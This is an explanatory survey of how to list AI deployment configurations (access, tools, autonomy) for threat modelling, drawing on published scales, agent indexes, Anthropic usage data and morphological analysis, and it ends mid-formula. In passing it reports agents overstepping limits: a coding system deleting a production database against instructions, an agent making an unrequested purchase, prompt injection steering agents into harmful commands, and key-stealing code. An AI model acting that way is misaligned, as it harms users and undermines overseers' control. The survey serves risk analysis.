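# Systematic enumeration of AI deployment configurations for threat modelling

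## What a deployment configuration is and why people list them

An AI model is a large file of numbers produced by training, and it does nothing until somebody runs it on a computer. Somebody must also decide who may use it, what other software it connects to, if any, and who, if anyone, checks its output before it has an effect. A deployment configuration is one complete set of such choices, with one setting for every factor that can differ between deployments. People who study the dangers of AI systems list configurations because a model that is harmless in one can be dangerous in another.

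People list deployment configurations for threat modelling, which means setting out who or what could cause harm, through which steps and under which conditions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the term mainly for cases with an adversary who means to do harm, but notes that other bodies, such as the US standards institute NIST, also count threats without one. The wider sense is more useful for deployed AI, which can cause harm that nobody intended. For example, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) describes a coding system that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent, Operator, that made a purchase when the user had only asked for the cheapest option.

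### One model in three deployments

Suppose a developer first offers its model to the public through a chat window. The model can only return text, so any harm depends on a reader acting on it, for example by following bad medical advice or using the text to carry out an attack. The developer can filter replies, keep logs and close accounts. Even this simple arrangement includes more than a model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model from the system around it, using the example of ChatGPT, which combines a model with a content filter.

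Next, a software company gives the same model a command line, the company's code and a network connection, and lets it work through tasks alone. Nobody checks the model's output before it takes effect, so a mistaken command can delete data, and a hostile instruction on a web page can lead the model to run a harmful command. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the dangers of such agents as "threats of delegated action, not of model output". It focuses on their authority to call tools and change a company's records, and deliberately leaves aside whether the model is well behaved or easy to trick into producing forbidden text.

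Finally, in an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The developer can't filter or log what people do with the downloaded copies, or stop misuse by closing accounts. Users can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer has fixed only one factor, access, and whoever downloads the file chooses the rest. Some people will run the model in a chat window, and others will give it a command line. A threat model for open weights therefore has to cover every configuration that a downloader could build.

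| | Chat window | Coding agent | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | The public, through the developer's service | Staff of one company | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| What it can reach | Nothing beyond the conversation | Command line, code, network | Whatever the user connects |
| What it does without approval | Writes replies | Many steps in a row | As the user decides |
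| Who can check | The developer | The company | Nobody, unless the user arranges it |

A test of the model alone would give the same score in all three columns. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks themselves, because harm also depends on how people behave and on the conditions of deployment. So far, the case that deployment conditions affect risk rests more on reasoning and incidents than on measurement. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) states that deployment settings correlate with the likelihood and severity of losing control of an AI system, and cites earlier reports for this claim.

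### Dimensions and values

Each row of the table is a dimension, a factor that can vary between deployments, and each entry in the row is a possible value. A configuration consists of one value from each row. Researchers have published graded scales for several dimensions.

The access level is who can use a model and in what form. It ranges from internal deployment, where the developer runs the model only inside its own organisation, to open weights. Wider access does not always mean more danger. *The Loss of Control Playbook* counts AI research and development among the high-stakes settings, partly out of concern that AI could speed up its own development, and a developer can use a model for that work without releasing it.

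An affordance is something a system's surroundings let it do, such as run code or send email. The *Playbook* separates affordances from permissions, which are the actions a system is authorised to take. In its example, a system may be able to reach a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but be unable to reach the site. Access and permission can each be present or absent, which gives four configurations, and the system can publish only in the one where it has both.

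The autonomy level is how much a system does without a person directing or approving it. It is not fully separate from the other dimensions because, as the *Playbook* observes, a system with permission to execute any code on a machine can do so without its overseer's knowledge, which in practice removes human oversight. The purpose of a deployment also needs a row. Scanning and transliterating archive documents for an army and helping to run its targeting system take place in the same environment, but a malfunction in the targeting work has far worse consequences.

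### Configurations and scenarios

A configuration is a state and contains no events. Touzet and colleagues define a scenario as a logically ordered chain of events that leads from one hazard, a source of risk, to a concrete harm. They require a well-formed scenario to name the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that may succeed or fail, and the final harm. The configuration supplies the prior conditions and many of the barriers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) requires, as part of its definition, that a risk scenario take account of the contexts in which the system may run.

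A worked example in Touzet and colleagues shows how a configuration differs from a scenario. A developer releases to the public, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can devise convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Three yes-or-no questions follow: whether somebody adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and, if they do not, whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The configuration is the public release with weak safeguards, and the answers to the questions make up the scenario. The same configuration could lead to a different scenario, such as fraud against pensioners, and the phishing scenario could also start from a leaked copy of a model that its developer never released.

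Events can also change the configuration. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes a hypothetical researcher who, over many conversations, becomes falsely convinced that a model is conscious and gives it internet access to "liberate" it. The harm happens after the model is connected, so an analyst who had examined only the original, offline configuration would have missed it.

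### How quickly the number grows

The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of values. If the first dimension has v₁ values, the second v₂, and so on up to the last of n dimensions, the total is

N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ.

Three dimensions with three, four and two values give 24 configurations, which fit on a sheet of paper. Ten dimensions with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. An analyst who spent one minute on each, without stopping, would need about two years. Adding a value to one of these dimensions increases the total much less than adding a new dimension. A fifth value in one of the ten raises the total by a quarter, to 1,310,720, while an eleventh dimension of four values quadruples it, to 4,194,304.

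The number of pairs of dimensions grows much more slowly than the number of configurations. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n dimensions, so five dimensions form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues give these figures for correlations between the parameters of a numerical risk model. If each dimension has four values, each of the 45 pairs of dimensions contains 16 pairs of values, for a total of 720. A small group can discuss that many, which is why cross-consistency assessment, a method of ruling out impossible combinations, works on values two at a time.

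### Listing compared with picking cases

Most published analysis begins with a case that somebody found worrying rather than with a table of configurations. Touzet and colleagues describe the public examples of risk scenarios as helpful but "not yet comprehensive", because they tend to stay within one field, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and seldom cover the whole chain from hazard to harm.

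The *Playbook* reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions from governance documents. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in pandemics, two in the failure of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and human manipulation. Extinction features so often partly because its economic cost is unusually easy to estimate, as the report acknowledges. The *Playbook* then drew its first list of high-stakes settings largely from the same scenarios. It included critical infrastructure because of two scenarios and the military because of two others, and added AI research because companies and researchers were paying it growing attention. This is a sensible way to start, but it could not have identified a setting that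 no author had written about and that was attracting no attention.

Under what psychologists call the availability heuristic, people judge an event likely when examples come easily to mind, and recent or widely publicised events come most easily. Touzet and colleagues warn that it can affect experts' probability estimates. It very probably also affects which cases reach the experts.

To list configurations, the analyst writes down the dimensions and their values, generates the combinations, and only then asks which of them could lead to harm. Some of these combinations will be ones nobody had considered. The analyst also has to strike out any configuration they want to exclude, so readers can see the omission and question the assumption behind it, which they couldn't do if the analyst had simply picked five cases.

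One objection to listing configurations is that it takes too much work. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations* proposes a way to avoid mapping every affordance and permission in advance. Analysts give the system test questions from its intended line of work, collect the wrong answers, and ask what damage each error would do if the system had the access the question describes. This is quicker and ties the analysis to mistakes a real system makes, but coverage then depends on which situations the test's writers thought to include. The paper offers the method as a complement to full mapping, which seems right.

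The other, more fundamental objection is that a list of failures may never be complete. Jackson and colleagues write that general-purpose AI can fail in new ways that are hard to enumerate, unlike a reactor or an aircraft, whose failure modes engineers can specify in advance. A list of configurations, however, covers what operators choose, such as who has access and which tools to connect. Operators can know what they chose even when they cannot foresee what the model will do. The *Playbook* similarly concentrates on the deployment setting, affordances and permissions, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control. This narrows the problem, but somebody still has to judge what a given model might do in each configuration.

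Jackson and colleagues describe a structural framework by Wisakanto and others that indexes AI hazards by four categories (capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and areas of impact) and examines how they interact, instead of sampling from commonly discussed attacks. They call it robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. No approach has become standard. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what that means.

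### Listing among older techniques

Koessler and Schuett reviewed other industries' methods for finding risks, for use by companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do as well as people or better on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They collected more than 100 techniques, starting from the international standard IEC 31010 and adding others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They excluded techniques that consider only business losses or neglect rare extreme events, as well as many of those built for routine human tasks or hardware reliability. They selected ten, giving priority to techniques that handle complex interactions and combine different people's views.

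Brainstorming was not among them, because many other techniques already include it. Fault trees were not among them either. A fault tree starts from an undesired event and works backward, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of failures that would produce it. Koessler and Schuett thought its binary events and linear causal chains were too simple for catastrophic risks from AI. Two years later, Touzet and colleagues were more favourable and sketched a tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Fault trees have another drawback for finding overlooked cases, because somebody has to name the harm before the work can start.

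Morphological analysis is the established name for listing dimensions and their values and then combining them. It is not among the ten techniques Koessler and Schuett recommend or in their appendix of rejected ones, but two of the recommended techniques use the same idea. One is scenario analysis, where a common procedure is to choose a few driving forces and combine them "in all possible consistent ways". Their example combines two government approaches to the energy industry with favourable or unfavourable development of natural gas, which gives four scenarios. The forces they suggest for AI, such as the number of AGI companies or the course of regulation, describe the world around a developer rather than the deployment of a model, but the same procedure can be applied to deployments.

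The second is the risk typology, a classification by abstract categories. Koessler and Schuett reproduce a grid from Google DeepMind researchers that crosses three technical sources of misalignment (a mismatch between a system's goals and its developers' intentions) with two paths to catastrophe. Four of the six cells contain published scenarios. The other two contain a question mark, and both concern catastrophes that arise from several systems interacting. A grid makes such gaps much easier to see than a reading list does. Further work has to settle whether the combination cannot occur or nobody has looked into it.

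Koessler and Schuett also produce a new case by recombining the categories of an older typology of global catastrophes. That typology sorts catastrophes by the critical system affected, how the damage spreads and why prevention fails, and it mentions AI only in connection with weapons. In the new case, food supply chains break down after coming to depend entirely on AI, because people trusted the machines too much. This is only one unquantified example, but it shows how recombining categories can produce new cases.

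The share of dangerous cells in a table of configurations does not measure the chance of harm, because most of a million configurations may be ones that no operator would ever choose. Probabilities have to come from another source. Koessler and Schuett most strongly recommend the Delphi technique for estimating likelihoods. In this form of expert elicitation, experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers, typically over two to four rounds. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of the technique's long-range accuracy, a 30-year exercise on the mental health profession in the United States, in which participants judged correctly whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. The organisers had supplied the scenarios, and unprecedented events are even harder to forecast.

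A list also cannot contain a dimension that nobody thought of. If the analysts never ask whether an agent keeps a memory between sessions, none of their million configurations will differ on that point. Koessler and Schuett find the same weakness in scenario analysis, which gives no guidance on choosing the driving forces and so depends on who takes part. Outside catalogues can help. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote theirs for use as a checklist, so that safety teams would be less likely to overlook a source of risk, but they warn that neither the catalogue nor anything derived from it is exhaustive.

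## Scales for access, tools and autonomy, tested on deployed agents

An analyst listing deployments can take values for access, tools and autonomy from published scales. These values are more precise than an entry such as "some autonomy", which one colleague might take to mean that a person approves every step, and another that somebody looks at the results once a week. Most of these scales first served another purpose, such as comparing release policies or designing products, and some levels measure more than their names suggest.

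### Levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release methods in six levels. Its examples, from 2018 to 2022, show how developers first released each system.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know the system exists | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use versions as the developer releases them over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
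| Hosted | Enter requests through an interface on the developer's servers | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes retrain the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run the model on their own hardware | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Download the training data, code and documentation as well | BLOOM, from a group of over 1,000 researchers |

Staged release is a schedule and the other five levels are states, so a model that moves from one state to another during a staged release needs two entries in a table of configurations. Solaiman also treats gating, where the developer selects who gets access, as a separate choice. A developer can gate hosted, API or downloadable access or open it to the public, but a fully open system has no gate by definition. The gradient therefore yields eight values if staged release is left out and gated and public access are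 counted separately. Gates on downloads are weak because anyone who has the file can pass it on. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

A model with published weights can still be too expensive or difficult for some people to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability, whether the developer has released something, from access, whether people can use it in practice. It groups the conditions for access under resourcing (hardware and running costs), technical usability (interfaces, skill and the ability to retrain) and utility (such as the languages a model handles and how much text it can take in). By the paper's estimate in early 2025, running Meta's open-weights Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight specialised processors,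 at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. By contrast, a small model that imitated DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer.

Users can alter a model even when its weights are private. Solaiman and colleagues compared two open-weights models with two closed ones, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and users could fine-tune all four, or train them further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can override a closed model's safeguards, even when the user intends no harm. The three headings list variables without levels, so they can't serve as a single row in a table. Separate rows for fine-tuning and hardware cost would be worth adding, since both affect who could misuse a model.

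The "fully closed" level of the gradient means only that outsiders have no access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on advanced systems that developers use internally, acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies organise such use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three ways in which internal deployment differs from public deployment: the system's configuration, privileged access and high-stakes applications. A model that no outsider can reach may therefore have more tools and fewer restrictions than the version on sale, so the analyst has to fill in the rows other than access separately.

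### Tools for perceiving, reasoning and acting

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI agents connect to other software. The categories come from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards:

- Perception tools let an agent read or sense something, such as a database, a screen, search results or a physical sensor.
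- Reasoning tools help it plan, calculate, simulate or manage its memory.
- Action tools let it change something outside itself. It can log in, operate a computer, run code, use a calendar or social media account, move a robotic arm, phone people or direct other agents.

Stein also separates narrow-purpose tools, which reach one constrained environment, from general-purpose tools, which reach an open one such as the web. Combined with the division into perception, reasoning and action, this gives six categories. For perception, a narrow tool searches a ticket seller's listings and a general one searches the internet. For reasoning, a narrow tool handles biomedical research questions and a general one audits any website for accessibility. For action, a narrow tool sends cryptocurrency and a general one controls a mouse. Stein considers general action tools the largest expansion of what an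 agent can do.

Another scale grades the stakes of a tool as low (below 50), medium (50 to 75) or high (above 75). The scores come from a US survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people and their employer, so they describe the occupation rather than the tool. Software that processes medical images can therefore count as high-stakes even though it cannot authorise a prescription.

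Stein gathered 73,338 possible MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents, and kept 19,388 after filtering. These offered 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, classified the tools, and 14 people each checked 100. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Agreement was lower, at 72%, on whether a tool's purpose was narrow or general, which six experts checked. That agreement was only "fair" by a measure that allows for chance, so findings about generality deserve more caution.

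Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to about 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period, and 94% of those downloads involved action. Among downloaded perception tools, 95% were narrow. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads.

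Downloads are a rough guide to use, because they count installations rather than the actions agents take. Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 servers, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers one tool that sends money and twenty that nobody uses, each installation still counts as 21 uses. The figures also leave out private tools and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

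### Autonomy as the user's role

An agent with powerful tools may still have to ask before using them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It grades autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | What the user can control |
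|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The whole workflow |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and expertise | Can pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent makes contact only when it is stuck, needs a password or must get approval for a consequential action | Can approve, reject or unblock |
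| L5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything | Can read logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues describe five versions of one agent to show that autonomy can vary while the model, tools and computer stay the same. Each version is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. At L1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. The L3 version proposes a plan and asks which literature to explore further, and the L5 version hands over a finished report. They also imagine an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator, so it has high autonomy but can do very little.

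Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to rate agents that companies build for themselves, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote control of undersea equipment. The same level name can mean different things in different scales. The "consultant" in Morris and colleagues' scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside several others, is an AI that takes part only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent does most of the work.

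Risk also rises unevenly from one level to the next. Feng and colleagues judge that an L4 agent that can earn money as soon as its user clicks "approve" poses similar risks to an L5 agent that needs no click. They also worry that users will approve requests without reading them. The agent would then operate at L5 in practice, while its documentation still listed it as L4.

### Profiles on four dimensions

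*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates a whole system on six-level scales for autonomy, efficacy (its ability to perceive and affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. The "principal" is the person or system that directs the agent.

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
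| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates a single task | Constrained effect in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Constrained effect through people, or intermediate effect in a simulation | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
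| 3 | Does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions | Constrained physical effect, intermediate effect through people, or comprehensive effect in a simulation | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Intermediate physical effect, or comprehensive effect through people | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most domains of human thinking |
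| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Comprehensive physical effect | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

The efficacy column combines how much the agent can change with whether its environment is simulated, mediated (the agent affects the outside world only through people) or physical. This reduces twelve combinations to six levels. A program that fully controls a simulation and a robot with a small repertoire of movements both get E.3, though threat modellers would treat them very differently.

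Software agents fit the efficacy scale badly. An agent that deletes a company's live database is not acting in a simulation or a physical space, and its environment is not mediated either, because no person stands between the agent and the damage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as initial guidance that needs refinement. Separate rows for the environment and the size of the effect would work better for listing configurations than a single efficacy score.

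Six levels on each of four dimensions allow 6⁴, or 1,296, profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel work out four of them. They rate the Go-playing program AlphaGo A.3, E.1, GC.2 and G.1, and a Waymo self-driving car A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2. The other two profiles are for a chatbot and a language model with tools, so this scale can be compared with the other scales.

### A chatbot and a coding agent on every scale

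The chatbot in the table below is ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 without tools. The coding agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, at its default settings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel did not rate Claude Code, so the last row uses their profile of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools. The other placements are based on the published definitions.

| Scale | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
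| Release | Hosted, public | Public, with the model on Anthropic's servers and the agent on the user's machine |
| Tools | None | Perception and action, including general-purpose tools such as running code |
| User's role | L1 | No single level |
| Profile | A.2, E.2, GC.3, G.3 | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.3 |

Claude Code has no single level because the user-role scale ties planning to approval. By default, the user must approve each action, as at L1, but the agent plans the steps itself, as at L3 or above. A user who switches to automatic approval can still interrupt the agent, so the closest level is L3 or L4, not L5. The model, tools and release method are the same in both cases. Claude Code therefore has several configurations, and a threat modeller has to specify which one the threat model covers.

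The two systems have surprisingly similar four-part profiles, differing by one level on each of three dimensions and not at all on generality. The tool scale shows a much larger difference, between a system that can only write replies and one that can run almost any program its user can.

### Thirty products in the AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 products available at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to reach at least L2, pursue broad goals through several tool calls, change its environment and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be prominent, open to the public, usable without engineering skills and general-purpose. These rules exclude internal systems and coding-only tools, so the Index can't be used to estimate how common those are.

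Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each product, such as when it asks for approval and whether users can stop it. They used public documents and, where possible, demonstrations, but ran no experiments. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and there were discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields. The developers had four weeks to correct the record, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

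The 12 chat products with tools mostly worked at L1 to L3. The five browser agents, which click and type on websites, worked at L4 or L5, and two of them gave the user no easy way to step in during a task. The other 13 were platforms on which companies build agents for routine work. Building an agent on such a platform is an L1 or L2 activity, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5. The documentation for six platforms describes agents that start when an email arrives or a record changes and run without human involvement.

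Single products also spanned several levels. Staufer and colleagues place OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4. Agents on HubSpot's Breeze platform are at L1 to L3 while someone is designing them and at L5 once automatic triggers start them. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but customers can turn this off, and HubSpot can't anticipate every setting where customers will use the agents.

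The Index appears to conflict with *Defining AI Agents*, which reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. "Fully autonomous" probably has a different meaning in each. A product reaches L5 if the user cannot take part while it works, even if it works badly, whereas a system reaches A.5 only if it can do all tasks without oversight. The level numbers don't match between the scales either, since Staufer and colleagues treat Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 as equivalent to L2.

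The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst for safety, where 135 of 240 fields had none. Nine products had a documented sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what an agent can reach. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously had no documented way to do so. A safeguard may exist without being documented, and the Index marks "none found" separately from a confirmed "none". The researchers counted products, so an agent with millions of users counts the same as one with a few hundred.

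### Anthropic's measurements of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records of agent activity from late 2025 to early 2026. One sample was 998,481 tool calls from customers who had built agents on Anthropic's API. The other came from interactive sessions with Claude Code, where the company could follow a task from start to finish. Claude classified the records and scored each tool call in the first sample from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Staff could not inspect the underlying data because of privacy rules, but they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

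About 73% of the API calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones.

Anthropic then grouped similar calls and plotted each group's average risk against its average autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. Attempts to plant hidden code that steals access keys did, with 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, although the company suspects that many such cases were safety tests. Cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, but the company could not tell whether the trades were real. Retrieving patients' records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy.

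The Claude Code sessions show that users change the configuration as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that the user noticed something on that occasion, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

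These percentages describe tool calls, not deployments, so an agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single bank transfer. The API sample also does not show what customers do afterwards, so a person may later review work that looked unsupervised. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Like the earlier Claude Code sample, it included only interactive sessions, which leaves out runs that another program starts with nobody at the keyboard.

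### Common, rare and unobserved configurations

Among the configurations, agents that use action tools for software work have the best evidence of heavy use, from Stein's download data and Anthropic's records of tool calls. In Anthropic's records, these agents run on a hosted commercial model and a person is usually involved. A survey of practitioners that Stein cites found that 68% of deployments were restricted, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. Browser agents and event-driven company agents with little supervision are on the market, but the Index cannot show how many people use them.

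Agents that combine high risk with high autonomy are rare in Anthropic's sample. This is only partly reassuring. To protect privacy, the company left out groups with too few calls or customers, a rule that tends to exclude unusual and dangerous deployments by a single customer. High-stakes action tools outside finance are also scarce in Stein's collection, though companies may have built others privately.

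The evidence is thinnest at both ends of the access scale. The tool study, the Index and Anthropic's measurements contain little about developers' internal use of their unreleased models. At the other end, Solaiman and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly monitor a model running on local hardware. Anthropic sees only traffic to its own models, and downloading an MCP tool does not show which model will use it.

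Separate percentages for each value also don't show how common a whole configuration is. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of calls (about 8,000) were irreversible actions, and 27% (about 270,000) had no apparent human involvement. From these figures alone, the number of irreversible actions with no apparent human involvement could be anything from zero to 8,000. An analyst would need counts of the values in combination.

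### Levels that mix ability with permission

Suppose a company buys an agent that can handle all its invoices alone in normal circumstances, which is A.4, and then requires a manager to approve every payment. If the analyst lowers the rating to A.3, the table no longer records what the agent could do if somebody removed the rule, but keeping it at A.4 leaves out the rule itself. A threat model needs both what a system can do and what its operator lets it do, and the level combines them into one rating.

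Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, but the result of their proposed test depends on both. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without user involvement, and rates it L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation and so on, until the agent passes. An agent might fail the first round because it stopped to ask permission, or because it was incompetent. A company could deploy the incompetent agent with no supervision, and it would still get a low autonomy level on this test. This seems backwards for safety, because an unreliable, unsupervised agent is an obvious source of accidents.

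Morris and colleagues' scale has the same overlap. According to *Defining AI Agents*, its levels of autonomy rise with its levels of generality. If an analyst entered both as rows, much of the table would be redundant, and overlapping dimensions are a known weakness of morphological fields. Some evidence suggests that ability and permission differ in practice. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than users give them, though it had to compare how models perform alone in idealised tests with ordinary work, where people interrupt and the agent asks questions.

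As a simple check, a property belongs in the deployment configuration if the operator could change it within hours without changing the model. Tools, passwords, network access and approval rules meet this test. Generality and the ability to manage many subgoals mostly don't, so they belong in a description of the model. For the coding agent, applying the test means replacing the single autonomy level with separate rows for who plans the work, which actions need approval and whether anyone can interrupt the agent.

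### Reasons for an empty cell

A combination with no known example may be impossible. Some combinations are impossible by definition, such as a fully open system with a gate (under Solaiman's definition) or an L5 agent that waits for approval (under Feng and colleagues'), and an analyst can delete those cells permanently. Others are impossible only while somebody maintains a barrier, so their cells should stay in the table with the barrier written beside them. For example, outsiders cannot run GPT-4 on their own machines because OpenAI keeps the weights private, but a leak would quickly change that, as it did for Stable Diffusion.

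A feasible combination may be absent from public data because nobody has found it worth building or because its developers keep it secret. For example, the medical tools that Stein found can process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Low demand or fear of liability might explain this, but hospitals might also have prescribing tools that they have no reason to publish on GitHub. Public data cannot show which explanation is correct. For internal deployment, secrecy is the more likely explanation, because developers certainly use their models internally and, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes, such use gives regulators no signal comparable to a public release.

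A cell can also look empty because of how researchers sorted the cases. General-purpose perception tools make up very few downloads, but agents may still read the open web often. A browser tool that can read any page can usually also click links and buttons, so it may count as an action tool.

Cells that are empty for lack of demand can fill quickly. Stein counted 47 MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. An analyst who deleted agents that spend their owners' money from a table in early 2025, thinking them unrealistic, would have had to restore them within about a year.

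## Morphological analysis applied to a small set of AI deployments

Published scales supply values for a table of deployments, called a morphological field in morphological analysis. An analyst still has to combine the values and then reduce the field by cross-consistency assessment, which means deleting every combination that contains two incompatible values.

### Zwicky's method and Ritchey's version

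Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed the method in the 1940s. In his Halley lecture at Oxford, Zwicky (1948) described it as "nothing more than an orderly way of looking at things". He thought its first fully conscious use had come in wartime research, when not even the richest country could afford to try every technical idea at random. His main example was the jet engine. That work produced several successful engines, but Zwicky acknowledged that the war had also given the engineers the means to build what they had analysed, so it is hard to judge how much the method contributed.

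Zwicky applied morphological analysis to the telescope in a simpler exercise, which Álvarez and Ritchey (2015) recount in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*. One dimension was the recording device, such as a photographic plate or a photocell. Another was what the optical parts do to the light, such as reflect or refract it. The designer then examines how every combination performs. In 1962, Zwicky classified 576 theoretically possible propulsion systems on six dimensions. Álvarez and Ritchey point out that the analyst has two conflicting tasks, discarding combinations that cannot exist and staying open to strange ones that nobody has imagined.

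Examining every combination is practical only in small fields. Ken Norris, whose firm used the method to design the Bluebird boats and cars, proposed in 1963 that computers could take over part of the elimination. The Swedish Defence Research Agency developed software for this in 1995, and Tom Ritchey, a research director there, later ran more than 100 projects with it. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes one on the future of Sweden's bomb shelters after the Cold War. The full field had ten dimensions and more than 500,000 configurations, and a six-dimension version cut down for teaching still has 2,304.

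Álvarez and Ritchey give examples from about 80 published articles, on subjects from engineering to management. These are good evidence that people in many fields find the method usable, but not that they discover more with it than they would have by other means.

### Judging pairs instead of configurations

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains the check on pairs with a model from a project for the Swedish National Rescue Services. The model describes how well prepared a rescue service is for accidents with hazardous materials. It has five dimensions, including planning, training and equipment. Four of them have four values and one has three, so the number of configurations is

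N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ = 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 768.

The number of pairs of values is a sum of smaller products, one for each pair of dimensions:

D = v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + … + vₙ₋₁vₙ.

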